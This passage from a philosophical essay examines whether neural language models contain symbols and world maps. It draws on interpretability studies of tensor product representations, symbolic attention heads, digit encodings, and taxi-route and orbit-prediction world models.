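Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, gives a vector to each word, called the filler, and to each position, called its role. We bind a filler to its role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. We then add the resulting matrices for all the filler-role pairs.

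Suppose the fillers are (1, 2) for "cats" and (3, 1) for "dogs", and the roles are (1, 1) for subject and (1, −1) for object. The table leaves out "chase" because it adds the same numbers to both sentences.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | cats: 1, 1, 2, 2 | dogs: 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Object | dogs: 3, −3, 1, −1 | cats: 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Total | 4, −2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

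The two sentences now have different vectors, and we can get the words back from them. To find the subject, we average the first two numbers and then the last two. For the first sentence this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for "cats". For the second it gives 3 and 1, the vector for "dogs". These averages are weighted sums, which any layer of a network can compute.

### Replacing the encoding with a formula

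Smolensky built his representations by hand. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a group that includes Smolensky, ask whether ordinary networks develop them in training. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. They record the vector that a trained network produces for each input.
2. They make a guess about the fillers and roles. For a list of letters, the fillers might be the letters and the roles their positions.
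3. They adjust a formula until its results are as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
4. They put the formula's vector in place of the network's own, let the rest of the network continue, and count how often the output is still correct.

The formula is

*E* = *W*(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**

Each **f** is a filler, each **r** is a role, and ⊗ is the multiplication used in the table. The matrix *W* and the vector **b** stretch, rotate and shift the result, so that the formula can fit a network whose axes have no obvious meaning. The third step finds values for every **f** and **r**, and for *W* and **b**.

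Unlike a probe, DISCOVER has to supply all the information about the input that the rest of the network needs, so its success is harder to dismiss.

McCoy and colleagues began by training four types of small network: multilayer perceptrons (the simple layered design described in the first section), recurrent networks, transformers, and a variant of the transformer that had to squeeze its whole input into one vector. Each network learned to copy a list of up to six letters, reverse it, or interleave letters from its two ends. They trained ten networks for each of the 12 combinations of network type and task.

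The best roles gave each letter's position counted from both ends of the list. With these roles, the average accuracy was above 0.99 for 11 of the combinations and 0.973 for the other. A formula that recorded the letters but not their positions did badly, but it worked well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. Another version, which identified each letter's position by its two neighbours, was less accurate even though it had 729 roles instead of 21, so the formula evidently doesn't succeed just by having many numbers to adjust.

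### Seven language models and four domains

A language model is harder to test because it produces a vector for every word at every layer. McCoy and colleagues first looked at the full stop, because it comes after the whole sentence and its vector might summarise the sentence. For each of seven models (Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b), they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector, then gave the decoder the formula's vector instead. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder still reconstructed every one.

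With more complicated sentences, the decoder was more accurate on the formula's vectors than on the real ones (0.96 versus 0.71 for the middle layer of GPT-OSS). McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a symbolic structure but implements it imperfectly, and that the formula provides a clean version. This is plausible, but the formula also starts from the correct words and positions, so it may restore information that the model had partly lost.

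The decoder was not part of the language model, so these results don't show that the model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore turned to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and replaced its vectors for every word or symbol that varied from one problem to the next, in all 25 layers. GPT-OSS then had to answer using only the substitutes. The six tasks covered four domains:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3;
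- logic, in the form of syllogisms;
- computer code, where the model had to predict the result of a short Python program;
- language, where it had to turn a sentence into the passive, the present tense or a question.

The most successful roles were specific to the task, such as "second letter of the list *x*" or "adjective describing the object". Each word's vector also had to include information about all the earlier words. With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

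### Moving a word to another role

If a sentence's vector is a sum of parts, we should be able to change one part and leave the rest alone. In the example above, we can subtract "cats" as subject from the vector for "cats chase dogs" and add "dogs" as subject:

(4, −2, 3, 1) − (1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, 3, 1, 1) = (6, 0, 2, 0)

The result is exactly the vector for "dogs chase dogs".

McCoy and colleagues made 31 kinds of edit like this in GPT-OSS, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits replaced a filler, for example changing a 3 to an 8 in an arithmetic problem. Others kept the filler and changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

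| Change of role | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

Editing a word's own vectors was nearly enough to replace that word. Moving a word worked much less well without also editing the vectors of other words. GPT-OSS seems to keep a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors but to spread the structure of the sentence across the vectors of many words.

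These edits help answer an objection a follower of Fodor might make. The word "cats" is physically part of a sentence on a page, but the vector (4, −2, 3, 1) doesn't contain the numbers 1 and 2 in any particular place, so it is unclear how "cats" could cause anything. The experiments show that removing such a part changes what the model does, as removing the word should.

The model's structure may still be simpler than that of human language. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers support at most a linear format of processing, while human language depends on richer ones. For the full stops, positions in word order fit better than grammatical roles, which might seem to support Klein. But in GPT-OSS, edits that respected sentence structure usually worked, while edits that respected only word order usually failed. This is evidence that the model represents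 more than word order, though it doesn't directly refute a claim about processing.

### Pairs the formula had never seen

A network could also store each pairing of a word with a position separately, with one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated vector for "cats as object". The formula might still fit, but the network would have a long list of pairings and no general way to combine words with positions.

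To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when fitting the formula. For instance, the data used to fit it never had the letter C in third place, although the network's training data did. If the network had stored the pairs as separate items, the formula could not predict the missing ones better than by assigning the leftover letters to the leftover places at random. Three missing pairs can be assigned in six ways, so a random guess has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. The formula did far better than that for every network except the standard transformers trained to interleave letters, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

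This isn't quite the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained, because the network had been trained on the pairs that were withheld from the formula. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might represent the combinations in its training data systematically and still have no suitable vector for a new one. This could explain why some networks with well-organised representations make mistakes when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar position.

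The study has other limits. It examines the vectors but not how the network makes them or what later layers do with them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products. Other well-known ways to encode symbols in vectors are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't show which encoding a network uses. The researchers also had to supply the roles themselves, and they chose tasks that, unlike ordinary conversation, a simple symbolic program could do perfectly.

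McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's position, which they call limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only ever realise them approximately. They reject both the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that networks merely implement them. One of their reasons for favouring limitivism is that the edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90% of the time. Limitivism predicts some failures, but edits to an exact symbol system could also fail if the researchers had guessed the roles slightly wrong or if the formula fit some words poorly.

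### Rules that apply to any word

A symbol processor also needs rules that operate on its symbols. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such rules in Llama3-70B, using patterns of random words. In an ABA pattern, such as "cat pen cat", the third word repeats the first. In an ABB pattern, such as "pen cat cat", it repeats the second. After seeing two examples of a pattern, the model correctly completed a third with new words 95% of the time. It could not rely on associations between particular words, because the words were random.

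Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each example and label the third word as an A or a B.
2. Symbolic induction heads use the labels in the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that has this label in the new example, and the model outputs it.

The last step resembles what a computer program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

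The two patterns above both end in "cat", but "cat" is an A in one and a B in the other. Yang and colleagues copied the output of the early heads at such a word from one prompt into a second, and the model's prediction shifted towards the answer for the first prompt's rule. The word was the same in both prompts, so the copied activations must have carried its label as an A or a B. When they switched off heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were off.

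The labels were not completely abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups also contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same kind of task to find out when such labels appear. In some networks, every word could be either an A or a B. In others, half of the words were always A and half always B during training. Both kinds answered new examples of the sort they had trained on almost perfectly. Li and Webb then changed the label inside the network by subtracting the average activation for A and adding the average for B, or the reverse. In the first kind of network, this switched the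 answer to that of the opposite rule 98% of the time, but in the second kind it almost never did. So two networks can give the same answers even though only one of them has an abstract label that controls its output.

The design of the network mattered much less than the variety of its training data. Even a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, developed labels that could be switched in this way. But Li and Webb's transformers reproduced only the first part of the mechanism found in Llama3-70B. They kept the two candidate words in separate groups of directions and rotated these when the rule required it, rather than predicting a label and retrieving a word. The labels are the clearest example of symbols in these networks, but the operation that applies them is geometric.

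It is also a very small symbol system. With only two labels, there is just one distance between them, so there is no pattern of distances for them to mirror. The experiments therefore can't show whether a larger set of labels would be arbitrary or lie in some meaningful order.

### Numbers, digit by digit

Numbers allow a more direct comparison because they have well-known analog and symbolic representations. A network could place 833 at a point on a scale, or it could store the digits 8, 3 and 3 with their positions. The two codes should lead to different mistakes. A small error on the scale would turn 833 into a nearby number such as 834, while an error in one digit could turn it into 823 or 633.

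Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found mistakes of the second kind. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When asked which of two numbers was larger, for pairs that differed in only one digit, the model was right about 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If it represented numbers as positions on a scale, its accuracy should have been much lower for pairs like 121 and 122 than for pairs like 121 and 921.

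Probes trained to place each digit of a number on its own circle, with 0 next to 9, recovered every digit about 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. Probes for most other number bases also did badly, which suggests that the models learned base 10 from their training text.

To see whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model produced exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, though about half of its answers were close. This is modest evidence, but the success rate is far better than the one in a thousand expected from replacing the number at random. They allow that the model may hold other representations of the same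 number.

This code looks symbolic because the hundreds, tens and units of a numeral are roles and the digits are fillers. But unlike an arbitrary set of ten symbols, the digits lie in order around a circle, and moving halfway around is supposed to add 5.

The model may not even have separate digits. Suppose it represents numbers on a smooth circle that repeats every 100 numbers, like one of the circles Feucht and colleagues found in a later version of Llama. Each number is then 3.6° from the next, and the numbers from 30 to 39 occupy an arc from 108° to about 140°. A probe can read the tens digit by dividing the circle into ten arcs, even though nothing in the model marks where one arc ends and the next begins.

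Smooth circles could also explain the mistakes. The numbers 823 and 833 share the same positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and 633 and 833 also share positions on circles that repeat every 20, 50 or 100. If one of the larger circles is slightly wrong, the answer could easily be off by exactly 10 or 100. So Levy and Geva's results are good evidence against a single scale, but they don't show that the code is symbolic.

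Other work suggests that there is a scale as well. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the activations for numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama and Mistral models. The distance between two numbers' activations depended on the ratio between the numbers, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. This pattern explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, while the number of digits explained only 8% to 15%. In early layers, moving the activations along the scale affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as moving them in a random direction. In the later layers, where the pattern was clearest, it affected them only about 1.2 times as much, so the model may make little use of the scale there.

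How accurately a probe can read the scale also depends on the text. According to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a probe on Mistral 7B recovered the size of numbers almost perfectly from synthetic examples in either decimal or scientific notation, but its *R*² fell to 0.51 on numbers in real research papers.

There is also some evidence that the codes aren't arbitrary. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that different families of models develop nearly equivalent, largely interchangeable wave-like codes for numbers. If models treated numbers as arbitrary symbols, we would expect their codes to be unrelated, as the words for "seven" can be in different languages.

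### Symbols that lie on a map

Whether networks contain symbols depends partly on how loosely we define a symbol. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, requires only that a symbol contain no smaller symbols and be distinct from other symbols. By this definition, the individual units of any neural network are symbols with numbers attached. This removes the conflict between the two views, but it makes the claim that networks contain symbols nearly empty, just as the claim that a network resembles its domain is nearly empty if any relation counts as resemblance.

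By the stricter definition in the first section, symbols have arbitrary forms, combine into larger expressions, and follow rules that depend only on form. DISCOVER provides good evidence of combination, and the work on Llama3-70B provides some evidence of rules. Neither shows that the forms are arbitrary. DISCOVER gives each filler whatever vector fits best, and the formula works equally well whether words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together or far apart.

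A tensor product representation preserves such closeness. If "kittens" has the vector (1.1, 2.1), near "cats" at (1, 2), then with the roles used above, "kittens chase dogs" is only 0.2 away from "cats chase dogs", whereas "dogs chase dogs" is 3.16 away. The parts of the sentence fill separate roles, as in a symbolic expression, and parts with similar meanings have similar vectors. McCoy and colleagues used only discrete fillers, but they point out that the formula allows graded ones, including blends of several fillers in one role.

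An experiment on GPT-OSS could test whether this matters. In an arithmetic problem, one could replace the filler for 3 with a vector halfway between the fillers for 3 and 5. If the numbers lie along a scale that the model uses, it should answer as if the problem contained a 4, but there is no reason to expect that answer if they are arbitrary symbols. A stricter test would shuffle the vectors for all the numbers and retrain the later weights. If the numbers are arbitrary symbols, the model should then perform as well as before.

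O'Brien and Opie, whose radical connectionism holds that networks represent only by resemblance, could probably accept most of these findings. They allow that a network can resemble an abstract domain, and sentences form such a domain. In the example above, changing the subject from "cats" to "dogs" moves the vector by (2, 2, −1, −1), whatever the object is. The same grammatical change always produces the same change in the vector. On this reading, McCoy and colleagues have found an analog representation of grammar, in which the relations among the vectors mirror the relations among the sentences.

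A similar pattern can appear in the weights. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) prepared networks to learn very quickly to alternate two tokens, such as 5 and 42. They added all the weights of a network that alternated 1 and 5 to those of one that alternated 2 and 6, then subtracted those of one that alternated 2 and 5. The resulting network alternated 1 and 6, although nobody had trained it to. Tenenbaum and McCoy describe such patterns as "geometric approximations to symbolic structure", but O'Brien and Opie could just as well call them a structural resemblance between the weights and the tasks.

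This reply protects the claim that networks work by resemblance, but it gives up much of what made the claim radical, which was O'Brien and Opie's denial that thinking uses symbols at all. If the resemblance covers only the grammar, and the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" are arbitrary, then those vectors are symbols and must get their meaning from something else. If the vectors for words also mirror relations among the things they stand for, the radical view is much easier to defend. Whether they do may well differ between number words, colour words and people's names.

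Mallory thinks that one transformer can use several formats, so it is a mistake to look for a single answer. In some systems, the code numbers that stand for words are purely nominal. Like the numbers on footballers' shirts, they have no relations that match relations among the things they represent. Directions in activation space can have an analog format. When attention operates on the relations between activations, the model can have structural representation in Mallory's stricter sense.

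This view fits the evidence better than either pure view. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention compares positions on a curve to work out how much space is left on a line, and a list of unrelated symbols would describe that poorly. In Llama3-70B, the labels A and B can apply to any words, and they don't resemble a cat or a pen. The code for numbers seems to combine the two formats, because it divides a number into several parts and gives each part a position on a circle. We therefore have to ask which format particular vehicles have in a particular operation, since a network that adds numbers on circles may still handle names as arbitrary tokens.

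## Does the resemblance hold to the world or only to the training data?

When Llama-2 arranges cities by latitude and longitude, three structures are involved: the cities on the Earth, the statistics of the text that mentions them, and the activations in the network. If writers mention nearby cities together more often than distant ones, the text partly mirrors the Earth. The network mirrors the text because it learns those statistics, so it may also mirror the Earth even if it works only with facts about words. Williams raises this possibility about BERT, whose representations of colour words could match real colours as a side effect of matching how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy".

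For exact matches this is simple algebra. If *f* maps cities to text statistics and preserves an order, and *g* maps text statistics to activations and preserves the same order, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) preserves it too. Real matches are only approximate. Suppose distances in the world and in the text have a correlation of *a*, and distances in the text and in the network have a correlation of *b*. The correlation between the world and the network can then be no lower than

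*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the minimum correlation between the network and the world is 0.62, so the network has to resemble the world fairly well. If both are 0.7, the minimum is slightly below zero, and the network need not resemble the world at all. An experimenter therefore needs cases where the text's structure differs from the world's to find out which one a network depends on.

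The best-known argument that text alone can't connect a system to the world comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). In their story, which Williams retells, two English speakers are stranded on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one speaker in the other's place. Its replies make sense, but it has no way of connecting the word "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

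The octopus story is most persuasive if an internal state can represent a thing only through a causal connection to it. A defender of the map view can reply that the octopus's memory might come to share the structure of life on the islands, and so represent it by resemblance. The problem with this reply is that the memory might mirror the islands only because the telegrams do.

### If Poland moved its capital

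A resemblance counts as a representation only if a system's success depends on it, so we need to know what counts as success for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news gets little publicity, and for a while most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

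To choose between these tasks, Williams asks what made the system's dispositions persist, as Shea does for the frog. In the first stage of training, each adjustment depends on the difference between the predicted word and the actual next word in a text. True continuations are often likely ones, but when a falsehood is likelier, this training favours the falsehood. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare pairs of answers and a separate network learns to predict their preferences. The raters may look for helpful, honest and harmless answers, so they can reject an answer because it is false. Williams therefore concludes that models trained this way can have the task of getting facts right.

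However, raters reward answers they believe are true. In the example, raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also have preferred "Warsaw", so their feedback ties the model to the world only as far as they know about it. Training that runs the code a model writes and checks the result doesn't depend on what raters know.

The task also doesn't determine which resemblance the model exploits. A model that only predicts words might still start from the true capitals. For example, it could continue a text by someone who is bad at geography by finding the right answer and then moving away from it. Or it could rely directly on which names go together in text. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these mechanisms. Australia's capital is Canberra, but writers probably pair Australia with Sydney more often, and the same may be true of Nigeria and Lagos, which is no longer the capital.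 One could adjust a layer to match either the real capitals or the common pairings more closely, and see which change improves performance more. For a model trained only on prediction, better performance means assigning higher probabilities to the words that actually come next.

A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which Williams discusses, comes closest to this experiment. They pushed the activations for city names in two models towards or away from the positions that a probe associated with the cities' real coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. But both models had been trained only to predict text, and Chen and colleagues scored them on true answers. They also didn't vary how well the activations matched the statistics of the text, so the study can't show whether that match or the match with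 the real coordinates mattered.

### How word counts produce circles and maps

We now know a good deal about how the statistics of text produce these shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other. If *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the frequencies of two words, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the frequency with which they occur together, their association is approximately

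log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

The association between two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, learn only from counts of how often words occur together. In effect, they fit the vectors so that their dot products match the associations.

Suppose the four seasons had these (invented) associations:

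| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Summer | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Each number depends only on how far apart the two seasons are, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. The vectors (1, 1) for winter, (−1, 1) for spring, (−1, −1) for summer and (1, −1) for autumn have exactly these dot products. For example, the dot product for winter and summer is −1 − 1 = −2. The four points are equally spaced around a circle in the order of the seasons, and the method placed them there using only the table.

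Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. When words form a cycle and have this symmetry, each main direction of the embedding is a wave, and the two slowest waves together form a circle. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the slowest wave runs from one end to the other, so a linear probe can estimate the date. Faster waves add ripples, like the twists in the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. The 48 contiguous US states don't form a regular grid, but their main directions also vary slowly across the map. The theory's predictions agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only the embeddings.

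Counting which words occur together is enough to produce a circle of months or a readable map of cities, so finding either in a network is weak evidence that it represents anything beyond how words are used.

An experiment by Karkada and colleagues makes the statistics look less superficial. They deleted every count of two months occurring together from Wikipedia statistics covering 25,000 words. The months (except "May", which they left out because it has other meanings) still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from the rest of the vocabulary, because "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A few such seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers argue that the circle is very hard to remove because the time of year is a hidden variable that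 affects how often many words occur.

The octopus therefore has better access to the islands than the story suggests, since the weather and the seasons shape the telegrams. But the seasons it learns about are those where the writers live. Much English text comes from the northern hemisphere, so a network trained on it would associate December with snow, even though December is summer in Sydney. The months come in the same order in both hemispheres, so we can't tell from the circle they form in a network whether it represents the seasons themselves or the writers' descriptions of them.

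### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Researchers can check a network's answers against a street map, a domain they know completely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of where New York taxi rides began and ended. They turned each ride into a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-east". They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, one on nearly shortest routes and one on random walks. The training data did not include the full map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

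All three almost always chose a legal next move. The first also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Vafa and colleagues argue that choosing legal moves is a poor test of whether a model has learned a map. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

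Their stricter test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. Even the model trained on random walks did so for only about half of the pairs of intersection and destination. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. They also forced detours on the model trained on shortest routes by replacing some moves with the legal move that the model ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of the moves reduced the share of valid rides from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%.

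Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the street map. They judged this by the models' behavior, although a probe of the activations in the model trained on random walks had identified the current intersection 99% of the time. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations in more detail and found a faithful map in the random-walk model. They averaged its activations at each intersection, then checked whether the activations on new rides were closest to the average for the correct intersection. They also trained probes to predict which intersection a given move would lead to.

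| Training routes | Same continuations accepted | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Next intersection predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The first column of figures comes from Vafa and colleagues and the other two from Beckmann and colleagues. The models trained on shorter routes have poor maps by both methods, so they are still good examples of accurate prediction without a coherent map. Random walks visit places in many more combinations, which probably explains much of the difference. But there were also 91 million random walks, compared with 2.9 million shortest routes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of route from the effect of the amount of data.

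The random-walk model also uses its map. Beckmann and colleagues edited its activations to move the taxi to another intersection one move from the destination. The model then chose the right move from the new position in 93% of 200 tests, but in only 8% when they used random intersections instead, which shows that it is sensitive to single positions. They also tested the streets by inserting the pattern for one intersection, giving the model a move, and measuring which intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the correct next intersection.

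Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's errors to crowding. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can take over. This happens mostly late in a ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that made up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides. When the researchers added the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for accepting the same continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvements were partial, and the researchers supplied information that the model had to work out for itself. But the edit wouldn't have helped if the rest of the map had been incoherent.

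The layout of this map reflects the training task more than the city. It is closer to a subway diagram, which shows what connects to what, than to a street plan drawn to scale. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns wherever they are in Manhattan, while neighbouring intersections have similar patterns less consistently. A probe can recover latitude and longitude almost perfectly, but Beckmann and colleagues don't show that the model uses these coordinates. It does use a representation of the direction to the destination.

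### Ellipses and forces

A network could also match the paths of objects without matching the law that produces them. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions had an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output forces, reasoning that a network that already used forces to make its predictions would learn this quickly and generalize correctly to new cases.

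The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

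They got a related result with an Othello network that they trained further to report the board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as those on the real one, so it had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure with orbits on how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own, initially random vector. The transformer had to learn from examples which intervals were adjacent, and it learned this badly. The best linear readout of the coordinates from these vectors had an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Without an accurate position for the planet, the transformer had little chance of calculating a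 force that depends on distance.

When Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves, with some noise added during training, the result depended on how many past positions the network could see. The reason lies in the equation for a planet's next position over a short time step Δ*t*:

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(before) + **a**Δ*t*²

Here **a** is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network given only the last two positions has everything on the right side of the equation except **a**, so it has to compute something equivalent to the force. A probe of such a network recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse with only about 0.9. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. In that network, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the force with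 only about 0.9.

Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so they haven't shown that the networks use these quantities. They also used simpler orbits, with a fixed mass for the sun. But their experiment suggests that "the world or only the data" is too simple a choice, because ellipses and forces are both features of planetary motion and both can be worked out from the positions. The networks with a longer context predicted more accurately, so training for accurate prediction can favour the ellipse over the forces. A network may resemble the world in ways that help with its task and still lack the structure a physicist would look for.

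### What is the whole network a model of?

The vehicles discussed so far are states inside a network. Some philosophers ask instead what the whole network is a model of, and several answer that it is a model of text.

Klein argues that language models model their corpus, the body of text they learned from, and not the human abilities that produced it, because transformers and human language processing differ in format. He accepts that language models represent the world, so he isn't claiming that their states are only about words. He also doesn't mean to belittle them. In his view, language is partly a technology for producing new language from old, and people and language models have learned to use it in different ways.

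In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant bases his answer on a theory of scientific models. He thinks norms of proper use determine what a map represents, rather than similarity or the user's intentions, since a map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone tries to use it to find their way around Brussels. He argues that the norms for language models concern text, because their makers train them on text and call them models of language, and because many of the units they process, such as the pieces "und", "es" and "ired" in "undesired", don't stand for anything in the world.

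Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, rather than simply the English language. The makers remove insults and sexual content from the data, favour pages that resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and then train the model to behave like a helpful assistant. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the user imagines how an exchange with such an assistant would go.

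Ruyant and Williams draw opposite conclusions from human feedback. Williams thinks it can give a model the task of getting facts right, while Ruyant thinks it moves the model further from any natural target and towards its makers' standards. They could both be correct, because accuracy can be one of those standards, and because Ruyant is asking what people may properly use the model to learn about, while Williams is asking what its internal states do for the model. The argument from pieces of words is also weaker for internal states, because Gurnee and Tegmark read a city's position from the activations at the end of its name, where the model has already combined the pieces.

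The same disagreement exists about networks that scientists use to study proteins or the weather. Emily Sullivan argued in 2023 that these networks represent their targets much as highly idealised toy models do. A toy model need not be very similar to its target if scientists interpret it in a way that supports sound inferences.

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies that scientists don't interpret most networks in this way. They usually reason with a toy model by letting its parts stand for parts of the target, but with an ordinary network they only read off the output and believe it. If that were enough for representation, the concept would be almost trivial. In Kieval's view, probes and interventions don't supply the missing interpretation, because they explain the network rather than its target, such as a protein or the weather.

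Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers build in knowledge of the target. AlphaFold2 predicts protein shapes, and its design encourages its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. This gives scientists some reason to trust that the network has learned real structure, even if they can't read it. The planetary networks fit this account well, since the forces became clear only after Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, a number they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's equations.

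### Images, sensors and actions

A network trained on images also has a middle structure between it and the world, made up of patterns of pixels instead of patterns of words, so a camera doesn't solve the problem. For instance, an instrument's readings of the cards shaped the weights of the colour networks. But a camera does connect a network to the world without relying on anyone's description of it.

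If image networks and text networks developed the same arrangement by these separate routes, the most likely explanation would be the world they have in common. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), predicting that large networks of all kinds would converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested whether the pictures that lay closest together in vision networks had captions that also lay closest together in language models. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

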